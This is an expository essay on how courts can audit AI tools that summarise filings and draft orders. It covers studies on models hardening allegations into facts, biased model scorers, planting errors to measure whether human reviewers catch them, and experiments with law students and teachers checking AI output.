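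These figures understate the loss in one respect, because a claim that kept only one of its two limitations counted as a success. They also exclude claims that the report didn't cite at all. Without the list of duties, the models cited 877 of 1,920 claims and kept at least one limitation for 467 of them, or 24% of all the claims. With the list, this share rose to 37%. Many omissions were probably reasonable, since the files were long and nobody had told the models to cite these particular claims.

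Without the duties, 251 reports cited only the witness who agreed with the inquiry's recorded position, while 164 cited only the opposing witness. It is hard to say what caused the difference, because the models hadn't seen that position, and in 80 of the 120 cases it came from an AI summary instead of the committee's own conclusions.

The experiment applies better to testimony than to pleadings. A witness who says "about 45, but it was dark" limits a factual claim much as a witness does who tells a committee that the data come from a single region. Someone condensing a long transcript is similarly tempted to keep the number and drop the qualification.

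A summary of pleadings has to preserve who is speaking and whether the other side disagrees, and RI-Bench didn't score either. A report could attribute the bare claim to the witness or adopt it as its own finding and receive the same label. Pleadings may also be easier for a model, because the document's title identifies the speaker and words like "alleges" recur. Some models may have written more firmly because the task called for a committee's report, which is supposed to reach conclusions, unlike a case summary. The results are a good reason for a court to run its own test, but 20% to 65% is not an estimate of how often a tool would misreport a lawsuit.

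### Rewriting tends to make claims firmer

Research on science and medicine suggests that the errors will more often overstate claims than understate them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and one model's paraphrase stated it as the explanation.

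The models changed the level of certainty in 37.5% to 75% of outputs on scientific findings and 12.5% to 38% of those on radiology. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On whole scientific abstracts, the models raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it, although the researchers hadn't checked the scoring of whole documents against human raters as thoroughly. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 still changed the certainty of 56% of findings when rewriting them as news, compared with 75% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

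Belem and colleagues didn't test legal text but name it as a subject for further work. They suggest that radiology may have been affected less because a model can't have seen the particular patient's case in training, whereas it may have seen similar scientific claims and copy their usual wording. If so, a model should handle facts about a particular accident better than points of law, which are general claims that it has often seen stated confidently, but nobody has tested this.

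Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In a court, a filing may become a summary, then part of a bench memo and then a paragraph in a draft order, possibly with a model rewriting it each time. An auditor should compare the last version with the filing, because each version may look faithful to the one before.

Which document a tool summarises also matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals, but a tool that summarises the introduction to a brief instead of the testimony behind it could well have the same problem, since lawyers write introductions to sound certain.

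Instructions help only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, the share of altered news rewrites fell from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty mainly made the models lower certainty about as often as they raised it. Errors in both directions are better for a court than errors in one, but a summary could still be badly tilted if it overstates one party's claim and understates the other's.

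An earlier study found that asking a model to avoid inaccuracies could make its summaries draw broad conclusions more often. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the source, such as "the treatment helps patients" where the source said "patients in the trial improved". Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 of the summaries contained one, rising to 80 when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies. On full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

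Those models are now old, and the Claude models in the study overgeneralised much less than the others. The measure is also stricter than a court would need, because it counts any change from past to present tense as a broader conclusion. But the two studies together show why a court can't rely on a model's settings alone. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes output least random, whereas Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness increased distortion.

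### What studies of legal summaries have measured

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI summaries of pleadings or testimony present allegations as facts or attribute them to the wrong party. The closest studies of legal summaries measured something else.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested whether summaries favour a side. They had two models summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, with prompts that assigned the role of judge, prosecutor or lawyer for one party, or no role. Other models then listed the facts in each decision, labeled them as favourable or unfavourable to one side and checked which ones the summary included. The score is a simple subtraction:

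tilt = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

In criminal cases, summaries from prompts that assigned no role favoured the defence by almost 5 points. Summaries from prompts to act as a defence lawyer favoured it by only 1 to 4 points, depending on which model did the scoring. The scores varied so much that such differences mean little. Three annotators with Swiss legal training saw a much clearer pattern, judging all of o1's defence-lawyer summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries.

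The annotators read only five criminal cases, and the defence prompt asked for supporting arguments, which would be easy to recognise. Still, the contrast suggests that a summary can include nearly the same facts for both sides and favour one through its wording. A court that checks only which statements appear would miss this, which is another reason to score the status of each statement.

The Swiss study can't show whether a model presents disputed points as disputed, because a judgment mostly contains facts that the parties accept or that one of them has proved. Cho and colleagues leave changes in hedging and certainty to future research.

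*Nyay-Darpan* (2025), which describes a tool for consumer cases in India, uses a measure closer to what a court needs. One of its criteria is whether the summary sets out the issues in a numbered list that clearly distinguishes the two parties' claims. But each summary gets a single yes or no, so one that misreports five claims out of 40 could still pass.

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot in which a model summarised transcripts of asylum interviews, which are close to testimony. Specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation doesn't report whether the rest presented the applicant's account as fact. The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, which makes such errors harder to catch.

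The tool went into full use in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing from a digital rights organisation. That month a minister told Parliament that officials must still read all the evidence in each claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). An official who reads all the evidence can correct a misleading summary, but may already have formed an impression from it.

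### The reply that a summary must compress

A defender of these tools can fairly object that a summary has to leave things out, and that one repeating "the plaintiff alleges" 40 times would be tedious to read. The guide for human writers in *Multi-LexSum* (2022), a collection of summaries of American civil rights lawsuits, calls for concise summaries that avoid legal jargon but include enough detail to explain what happened.

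The objection is a good defence of omissions. The auditor should therefore mark in advance which disputed statements could affect the outcome, and count an omission as an error only if it removes one of those. If both statements left out in the worked example were about the colour of the car, the summary is probably better without them.

The need for brevity is a much weaker defence of turning allegations into facts. Adding "the plaintiff alleges" to 40 statements would take 120 words, which is a lot for a one-page summary. But the writer can instead group each side's statements under a heading such as "The plaintiff's account", and raters should count a statement under such a heading as kept. Belem and colleagues also found that shorter outputs didn't fully explain the increase in certainty, because it remained when they compared texts of similar length.

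A prompt that asks for plain language can make a disputed point look settled. The prompt in *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal claims, tells a model to write simple statements of what the law allows and to avoid phrases like "the court found". That is reasonable for test questions about Supreme Court decisions, but in a court's summary tool the same instruction would remove the words that separate one court's view from settled law. If staff use a prompt like this, the auditor should test the tool with and without it.

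*Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) treats predicting the facts a court would find from the parties' claims and evidence as a separate task. A tool that resolves disputes while summarising is making that prediction without flagging it to the reader.

### Letting a model do the scoring

Scoring 40 statements in each of 50 summaries requires 2,000 judgments, so a court will want to automate some of them. Searching for words like "alleges" isn't enough, because a summary can attribute a statement in many ways. A second model can do better if the court gives it the original statement, its status and the summary, and asks only whether the statement appears, whom the summary attributes it to, and whether each qualification is still there.

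The scorer should also have to quote the passage it relied on, and ordinary software can check that the quotation is in the summary. In the parliamentary experiment, 93% of the scorer's judgments passed this check, and the experiment used fixed text patterns for the rest. A court would do better to have a person judge those.

A scorer can agree with the majority of human raters even when the raters disagree with each other. The scorer in that experiment agreed fairly well with the majority of three annotators (a kappa of 0.68), and both put the rate of lost limitations in the sample at 47%. But the annotators' individual figures ranged from 14% to 85% because they disagreed about what counted as losing a limitation. The experiment is therefore better for ranking models than for measuring an absolute rate. Under the most lenient annotator's reading, the benefit of the list of duties disappeared.

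Xie and colleagues then replaced the labels with factual questions, such as whether the report kept each limitation, and tested the questions on 12 claims. Two new annotators agreed on 9 claims, and a third person settled the other three. The scorer matched the final human judgments on all 12. The trial is too small to prove much, but it supports splitting the judgment into questions before automating it.

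People find it especially hard to agree on how certain a statement sounds. In the study by Belem and colleagues, individual raters' judgments had an average correlation of only 0.34 with the consensus of the other raters, while the automated scorer's judgments had a correlation of 0.47. The scorer was about as good as a typical rater, but that is a low standard because the raters agreed so little. A court will probably find it easier to score who is speaking than how sure they sound, and it should report the two scores separately.

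When an automated scorer compares two summaries, the order in which they appear can decide the result. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's preference depended on the order, and in 794 of them the model picked whichever summary came second. An auditor who uses a model to compare the original and party-swapped summaries should run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the preferred summary changes.

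The examples in a scorer's prompt can also bias its scores. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that, in tests on questions about videos, a scorer's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 points higher than that of humans when three-quarters of its examples were acceptable answers. With balanced examples, its rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate. A court could therefore overrate a poor tool if most of the examples it gives its scorer show disputed points correctly kept as disputed.

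As with citation checkers, false alarms distort the results most when real errors are rare. Even in the worked example, where the true rate is 13%, a scorer that caught every statement turned into fact but also wrongly flagged 5% of those kept as disputed would give a rate of about 17%. A person should therefore read every statement the scorer marks as turned into fact, and a random sample of those it marks as kept to find errors it missed.

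## Planting errors to test the people who review AI drafts

The harm an AI tool's errors do depends on how often they occur, how serious they are and how likely someone is to catch them in time. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail, but not how likely people are to notice. A court can measure this for its own reviewers by planting errors in some drafts, recording each one and counting how many the reviewers flag. Ordinary work doesn't provide this measurement because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed.

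### Precedents from airports, software and medicine

Many airports test their staff this way. A system called threat image projection inserts recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and tracks whether the screener notices them. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from an airport where screeners found 88% of the planted threats.

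The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag. Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real ones the screeners would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more planted threats also do better on certification tests.

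Software developers plant bugs in a program to see how many the testers find. Cameron (2013) teaches students a version in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* in which nobody tells the testers about the planted bugs. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and traces the arithmetic to wildlife surveys. Biologists catch some fish, tag them, put them back and catch a second batch. The share of tagged fish in the second batch roughly equals the share of the whole population they tagged. Developers use planted bugs like the tagged fish to estimate how many real bugs remain.

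The closest precedent for a court is a hospital study. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of those. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 images in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

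### Why rare errors are easier to miss

About 1% of patients in the hospital's ordinary work had cancer during the study, compared with 50% in the announced session. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals were no less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

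A clerk who checks an AI draft is in a similar position, because nearly all the citations are sound and nobody points out the bad ones the clerk missed. But the effect may differ in size for clerks. The experiments Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and letters, and participants often had only seconds to decide. A clerk has longer, can settle most doubts by reading the source, and can go back to a citation before the judge signs. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that their misses fall sharply when they can correct hasty answers. The hospital's 30% is therefore no guide to how many errors law clerks miss, but it is a good reason to keep errors rare in the test, because reviewers will probably do better on drafts full of errors than in ordinary work.

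Planting errors can also change what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for two rare letters. The researchers added trials with planted targets, 80% of them showing one letter and 20% the other. Detection of the more frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change that could easily be chance. A court that plants mostly fake cases may teach its reviewers to look for fake cases while they still miss misstated holdings.

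### Choosing and grading the errors

The planted errors should therefore resemble the tool's own. A court that has audited the tool's citations and summaries knows which errors it makes and in what proportions. If the tool produces eight unsupported citations for every fabricated one, a test made up mostly of fabricated citations will show little about how well reviewers catch the errors they actually face. The best errors to copy are those found in earlier audits, because they are written in the tool's usual style. Examples from staff training are a poor choice because reviewers may recognise them. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, which tested 124 screeners, used no items from the airport's training system.

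Someone should also grade each error for difficulty and harm before the test, because the two often differ.

| Planted error | Difficulty | Harm if it reaches an order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A case that does not exist | Low: a lookup exposes it | High if the ruling relies on it |
| A page reference that is three pages off | Medium: the reviewer has to open the page | Usually low |
| A real case with its holding reversed | Medium: the reviewer has to read the opinion | High |
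| An allegation presented as fact | High: the sentence reads naturally, and the reviewer has to compare it with the filings | High on summary judgment |
| A controlling case deleted from the draft | Very high: nothing in the draft is wrong | High |

The difficulty grades in the table are guesses, and a court can replace them with measurements. Riz à Porta and colleagues calculate a planted threat's difficulty as the share of its appearances that screeners missed. A court can do the same by trying the errors on a few people who won't take part in the test. A judge or senior lawyer can assess the harm of an error by asking whether it would change the outcome, mislead a later reader or merely need correcting.

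The results should list each harm grade separately, because reviewers who find 12 of 20 errors may have found all ten trivial ones and only two of the ten serious ones. The results should also give a separate count of deleted cases.

### How many to plant and how to hide them

Suppose a court uses 50 AI drafts, each with 20 statements that cite a source. It plants one error in each of 20 drafts and leaves the other 30 unaltered. Planted errors then appear in 2% of the 1,000 statements, and reviewers can't assume that every draft has one. The unaltered drafts may still contain the tool's own mistakes, so someone has to check each statement a reviewer flags against its source before scoring the flag.

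Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share that reviewers catch. The table shows the 95% confidence interval if reviewers find 60% of them, assuming each find is independent of the others.

| Planted errors | Found | 95% interval for the hit rate | Drafts needed at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 50 |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | 125 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 250 |

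The hit rate is recall measured on planted errors. A court could easily narrow the interval by planting five errors in every draft, but 25% of the statements would then be wrong and reviewers would soon notice. A small court would do better to spread the test over several months, as the hospital did, or to run it jointly with other courts.

The person who plants the errors should not review the drafts or hand them out. File names, fonts and editing history have to match those of unaltered drafts. If a case is altered, every mention of it in the draft has to change, as in the briefs that Liu and colleagues used. Finally, someone who doesn't know what was changed can try to pick out the altered passages by style alone, and the court can rewrite any that stand out. Reviewers should send their flags to the coordinator privately, because a reviewer who tells a colleague about a strange citation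 may alert the whole office.

### Telling reviewers or keeping them unaware

A court can tell reviewers that drafts may contain planted errors, or it can plant errors in what looks like ordinary work without telling them. An announced test measures what reviewers can find when they are looking for errors, whereas an unannounced test measures what they find with their usual workload and their usual trust in the tool.

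Comparing the two results helps a court choose a remedy. If reviewers find 85% of errors when told to expect them and 60% when not, they know how to find most errors, and more time or fewer drafts will probably help more than further training. If they find 60% either way, they may need training, better access to sources or software that checks quotations.

Awareness may not explain the whole gap in the hospital study, because the announced session also took place in a laboratory and had far more cancers. Evans and colleagues couldn't avoid this, since radiologists would have noticed at once if half their patients had cancer. A court can avoid it by assigning reviewers at random to the two versions, with the same drafts, deadlines and share of errors, so that only the instructions differ. It will need more than 20 planted errors in each version, though. With 20 in each, a gap as large as 85%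 against 60% would arise about 15% of the time even if the instructions made no difference.

Complete secrecy is unnecessary and unfair. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part in a study, and none reported recognising a planted case. A court can likewise tell staff that it will plant errors in the next year without saying when. The warning may make them somewhat more careful, so they will probably perform slightly better than usual.

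If the aim is to measure how well reviewers catch errors, feedback should wait until the end of the test. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on missed targets as a way of improving detection, so giving it during the test would distort the measurement. A court that mainly wants to catch more errors should also consider having a second person review each draft. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

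### Estimating how many errors remain

Suppose the reviewers find 12 of the 20 planted errors. They also find 9 natural errors, meaning errors that the tool itself made. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the 9 are about 60% of all the natural errors:

estimated natural total = natural errors found × planted errors / planted errors found

This gives 9 × 20 / 12 = 15, so about 6 natural errors remain in the drafts.

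The estimate is less precise than it looks. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. If the 21 errors found are a random sample of all the errors in the drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of natural errors is 9 to 31, so between 0 and 22 of them could remain undetected.

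A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if the planted errors are easier to find than the natural ones. On average, the method gives:

estimate = true number × (natural hit rate / planted hit rate)

If reviewers find 60% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones, the 9 natural errors they found come from a total of about 30. A court that applied the 60% rate to both kinds would estimate that 6 remain when the real number is about 21, and the counts would not reveal the mistake. The Air Force report describes the same problem in software, where some bugs are consistently hard to find and the estimate in effect covers only the easier ones. The estimate can also be too high if the planted errors are unusually subtle. In a court, an estimate that is too low seems more likely, because errors that are easy to invent and record tend to be easy to check.

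Calculating the estimate separately for each grade of difficulty removes some of the bias. In this example, the totals are the same as before, but most of the natural errors that reviewers found were hard.

| Difficulty | Planted | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | Estimated natural total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Hard | 10 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Both, calculated separately | 20 | 12 | 9 | 23.3 |

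About 14 natural errors now remain instead of 6. The figure for hard errors is very uncertain because it is based on only three finds. Grading also can't account for a type of error that nobody thought to plant. A court should therefore have two people outside the test check some of the drafts against every source, without a time limit. If they find many more natural errors than the formula predicts, the planted errors were too easy.

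### Counting false alarms

Reviewers' hit rate means little without their false positive rate. In the example, if the estimate of 15 natural errors is right, 965 of the 1,000 statements are correct. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of the correct statements, they raise about 48 false alarms along with their 21 correct flags.

Psychologists combine the two rates in a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

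d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 60% it is 0.25 and for 5% it is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9. A reviewer who flags at random has equal hit and false positive rates, so d′ is zero.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False positive rate | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
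| B | 80% | 15% | 1.9 |
| C | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |

Reviewer B finds more errors than A because B is more willing to flag statements, not because B is better at telling errors from correct statements. Whether a court prefers A or B depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless check. Reviewer C has the same hit rate as A but is clearly worse at telling errors from correct statements.

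The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss rare errors. If they have become reluctant to flag, as Caruso and colleagues' results suggest, telling them to report any doubt should raise the hit rate, but also produce more false alarms. At the hospital, the radiologists' false positive rate was 20% in ordinary work and 27% in the announced session, a difference that could be chance. Combined with their hit rates, this gives a d′ of about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the announced session. These are rough figures for the whole group, but they suggest that the radiologists were also somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in ordinary work.

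With only 20 planted errors, d′ is as uncertain as the hit rate. The hit rate's interval of 39% to 78% corresponds to a d′ between about 1.4 and 2.4, even if the false positive rate is exactly 5%. d′ also can't be calculated when a reviewer has no false positives, because the z of a zero rate is infinite. A common fix is to replace the zero rate with 1/(2N), where N is the number of correct statements. The court should publish the raw counts with d′ so that others can check it.

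### Keeping planted errors out of real orders

Cameron quotes a warning from a standard guide to software engineering: "Inserting faults into software involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". Courts face the same risk. In both the New Jersey and the Mississippi cases, chambers posted an early draft by mistake, and an error planted in either draft would have become part of a federal order.

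The first tests should use closed or simulated cases, so that a mistake can't affect anyone's rights. For an unannounced test, a court can copy Evans and colleagues, who added fictitious patients to a hospital's queue instead of altering real patients' scans. They invented names and identity numbers for the fictitious patients and blocked official reports on them. Radiologists were told a case was planted only when they tried to enter a final abnormal report.

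A court could add invented requests to a busy queue such as the one for default judgments in Los Angeles. This would be much harder in a complex lawsuit, where a clerk who looked up the docket would quickly discover that the case didn't exist.

Whatever the cases, the court needs a register of every planted error. For each one it should record:

- the draft and the exact place in it
- the original and the altered wording
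- the type, difficulty and harm
- who planted it and when
- whether a reviewer found it
- who removed it, and who confirmed the removal

Someone other than the reviewers should keep the register, and a second person should be able to open it in an emergency. The court also needs a safeguard that works even if everyone forgets about the test. It can set its signing and filing software to reject any document whose hidden identifier is on the register, and staff can keep altered drafts in a folder from which nobody can file. A visible warning on the draft would be safer, but it would show reviewers which drafts to check.

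After the test, the coordinator should show reviewers every planted error in their drafts, including those they missed, and let them challenge the scoring. Some challenges will be right, for example because the page cited in an altered reference still supports the statement. Staff should be able to decline to take part without giving a reason, and their scores should stay out of performance reviews. Otherwise, their consent won't mean much.

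Individual scores would be nearly worthless anyway in a test this small. If five reviewers share 20 planted errors, each sees four. A reviewer who finds two has a hit rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 85%. Evans and colleagues had only about eight planted cases per radiologist, so they treated the whole practice as a single observer. A court should report results only for groups and delete the reviewers' names after the debriefing.

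### The objection from judicial independence

Some judges will object to being tested. They have to decide cases without pressure from the government, the parties or their own court's administrators, and a hidden test comes close to surveillance of how they work. A low score could influence promotions, case assignments or a re-election campaign, and a losing party might cite it to attack a judgment. A judge who expects to be tested on AI drafts might also spend time the case needs on looking for planted mistakes.

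The usual reply is that the test doesn't examine anyone's decisions, since whether a quotation appears on page 448 has no bearing on how a judge should rule. Williams reports that New York's guidance lets judges delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. A judge who doesn't notice that a draft misstates a case has in effect let the tool make part of the decision, so on this view testing the review helps to protect judicial independence.

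This reply works only for errors that anyone can verify. Judges can reasonably disagree about how broadly to read a precedent, and an administrator who marks one reading as an error is grading legal judgment. Tests that include judges should therefore plant only errors that all competent lawyers would agree are errors, such as an invented quotation or a party who was never in the case. The court can test clerks on subtler errors, with judges writing the answer key.

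The worry about disclosure is harder to answer, because a promise of confidentiality may not bind anyone outside the court. New York's court system keeps the prompts that judges and staff write as records subject to audit and disclosure, according to Williams. Test scores could be treated the same way. The court should find out before the test which records it would have to release. Even then, it would be safest not to record scores under judges' names.

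The objection is strongest against a secret test that administrators impose on judges in live cases, and a court has little reason to run one. Clerks and other staff do much of the checking, and a test designed by the judges and based on closed cases would measure that work without involving any pending decision. Judges who want to know what share of the planted errors they catch can take the same test privately and keep the result to themselves.

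## What experiments show about reviewers catching AI errors

No one appears to have published a study that planted errors in AI drafts to test whether judges or law clerks would catch them. The closest evidence comes from studies of law students who checked debt cases with an AI assistant, Greek teachers who corrected wrong grades, and AI models acting as judges. Experiments on sitting judges have measured how they used AI or decided cases, not how many errors they caught.

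### Law students with an AI assistant

The team that audited 188 default judgments in Los Angeles also built an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, for reviewing such cases. For each legal requirement, the assistant found the relevant pages and copied out quotes and tables. Ordinary software then discarded any quotes or tables it couldn't find in the file. The assistant used the rest to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation, and the reviewer could open each quote on its original page.

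Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, which a court attorney helped design, the team randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Both groups used the same checklist and had up to ten minutes per case. The results cover 204 case reviews in each group, scored against the answer key.

Students judged about 94% of requirements correctly with the assistant and 88% without it, a gain of 5.3 points before rounding. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement with it.

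Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the students found more defects. The next table shows recall and precision for the five requirements that some cases failed. The counts in brackets follow from the published rates.

| Requirement | Recall without the assistant | Recall with it | Precision without | Precision with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment and time limit | 0.91 (29 of 32) | 0.97 (31 of 32) | 0.41 | 0.57 |
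| Debtor's address | 0.68 (13 of 19) | 0.63 (12 of 19) | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Request matches the complaint | 0.61 (11 of 18) | 0.94 (17 of 18) | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 0.79 (11 of 14) | 0.86 (12 of 14) | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 0.50 (3 of 6) | 0.50 (3 of 6) | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Recall fell for the debtor's address because students with the assistant found one fewer defect, which is no evidence that the assistant made them worse at finding wrong addresses. The evidence of improvement is almost as weak for the last payment, where they found two more defects, and for the written-off balance, where they found one more.

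Only the check of the request against the complaint shows a large rise in defects found, from 11 without the assistant to 17 with it. Worledge and colleagues say that even this rise reflects one or two cases, which is possible if several students reviewed the same case. Across all five requirements, students found 67 of 89 defects without the assistant and 75 with it. Excluding the request check, the totals are 56 and 58 of 71. For defects serious enough to prevent judgment, they are 8 and 9 of 11.

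False alarms fell much more. The published rates imply that students rejected about 130 sound items on these five requirements without the assistant and about 70 with it. The assistant therefore improved accuracy mainly by reducing false alarms. That would save a court work, but the trial provides only weak evidence that the assistant helps reviewers find defects.

### When the assistant was wrong

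The 89 defects were in the plaintiffs' filings. To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues examined requirements where the assistant's own recommendation was wrong. Students using the assistant corrected most of these mistakes but accepted some on points that unaided students had judged correctly. This affected few cases on any one requirement, and the benefit of following correct recommendations outweighed this harm.

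Comparing the students with the assistant working alone is less reassuring. The assistant was right on about 93% of requirements and the students who used it on about 94%, a difference that could be chance. The assistant gave roughly 104 wrong recommendations out of 1,428, and these students gave about 90 wrong answers. If they corrected more than half of the wrong recommendations, they must also have overturned about 40 correct ones. A court that runs a similar test should count the errors its reviewers introduce as well as those they remove.

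These mistakes occurred naturally, so the researchers couldn't control how many there were or how hard they were to spot. The most harmful mistake, telling a reviewer that a defective filing is fine, could happen only on the 89 items with a defect. A trial with planted errors could include enough mistakes of this kind to measure how often reviewers accept them.

The students were also new to the work, whereas court staff often have months of experience and hundreds of completed cases. Experienced staff might notice a strange recommendation sooner, or they might come to trust a tool that is usually right. A single four-hour session can't show which. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, where staff have about four minutes per case instead of ten.

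Checking a yes-or-no recommendation with a quote beside it is also much easier than checking a draft order. A draft can contain dozens of claims, many without a quote, and the reviewer has to decide which ones to look up.

### Wrong grades from a colleague or an AI

People may also treat an error differently if they think an AI made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10.

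The suggested score was always wrong by three points. The fair score was 8 in the exercises with four correct answers and 2 in the others, which had only one. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the suggested score came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Suggested score | Average distance from the fair score, colleague | Average distance, AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
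| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too low | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too high | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested score was too low, the AI label left teachers 0.30 points (22%) further from the fair score, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggested score was too high, the label made no clear difference, although the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as 0.30 points.

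Most of the error remained whichever label teachers saw. Even when a low suggested score was labelled as a colleague's, teachers' final scores were an average of 1.38 points away from a fair score that they could work out from the list. The suggestion may have influenced their scores, but the experiment had no group that graded the same work without one.

The list made the mistake easy to see, so the AI label probably made teachers less willing to overrule the score rather than less able to notice the error. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a strict AI as competent. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked teachers about competence only after the grading, and teachers on average rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's.

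The label's effect on low scores was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but a court shouldn't assume that its most technically confident clerk will be the most careful reviewer.

A grade is very different from a legal draft, but a court could copy the experiment's design. It could give all reviewers the same draft with planted errors, tell half of them that a colleague wrote it, and explain the deception afterwards. Some errors should favour the plaintiff and others the defendant, because people may defer to the tool more when it favours one side than when it favours the other.

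### An AI judge that avoids an error without correcting it

RI-Bench, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, had a parliamentary part, which tested witnesses' limitations, and a court part, which put an AI model in the judge's role. For each of 120 US Supreme Court cases, the model received the facts, the legal question and excerpts from both sides' arguments, then wrote a ruling.

In one side's excerpts, the researchers changed a procedural fact, most often the lower court's decision. They also gave the model the record with the correct fact, so it could find the error by comparing the excerpts with the record. Eight models ruled on every case, both with a basic prompt and with one that listed the judge's duties, including evaluating arguments by the evidence in the record.

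Only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%) repeated the planted error as fact, and three of the eight models produced 81 of those. The true figure may be lower, because human raters confirmed only 5 of the 15 apparent repeats they checked.

Far fewer rulings openly corrected the lawyer's mistake than avoided it. With the basic prompt, 9% corrected it, and with the list of duties, 25% did. The other rulings that avoided the error either gave the correct fact without mentioning the mistake or left the fact out.

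A ruling can avoid an error for several reasons:

- The model compared the argument with the record and noticed the conflict.
- It took the fact from the record without noticing that the lawyer had said something different.
- It already knew the case from its training data.
- The ruling didn't need the fact.

Only the first of these is detection. An open correction is good evidence of detection, but a model might also notice an error and use the right fact without mentioning the error. With the basic prompt, the models could therefore have detected the error in from 9% to about 97% of cases. The median model run opened every file in the case folder, but this doesn't show that the model compared them.

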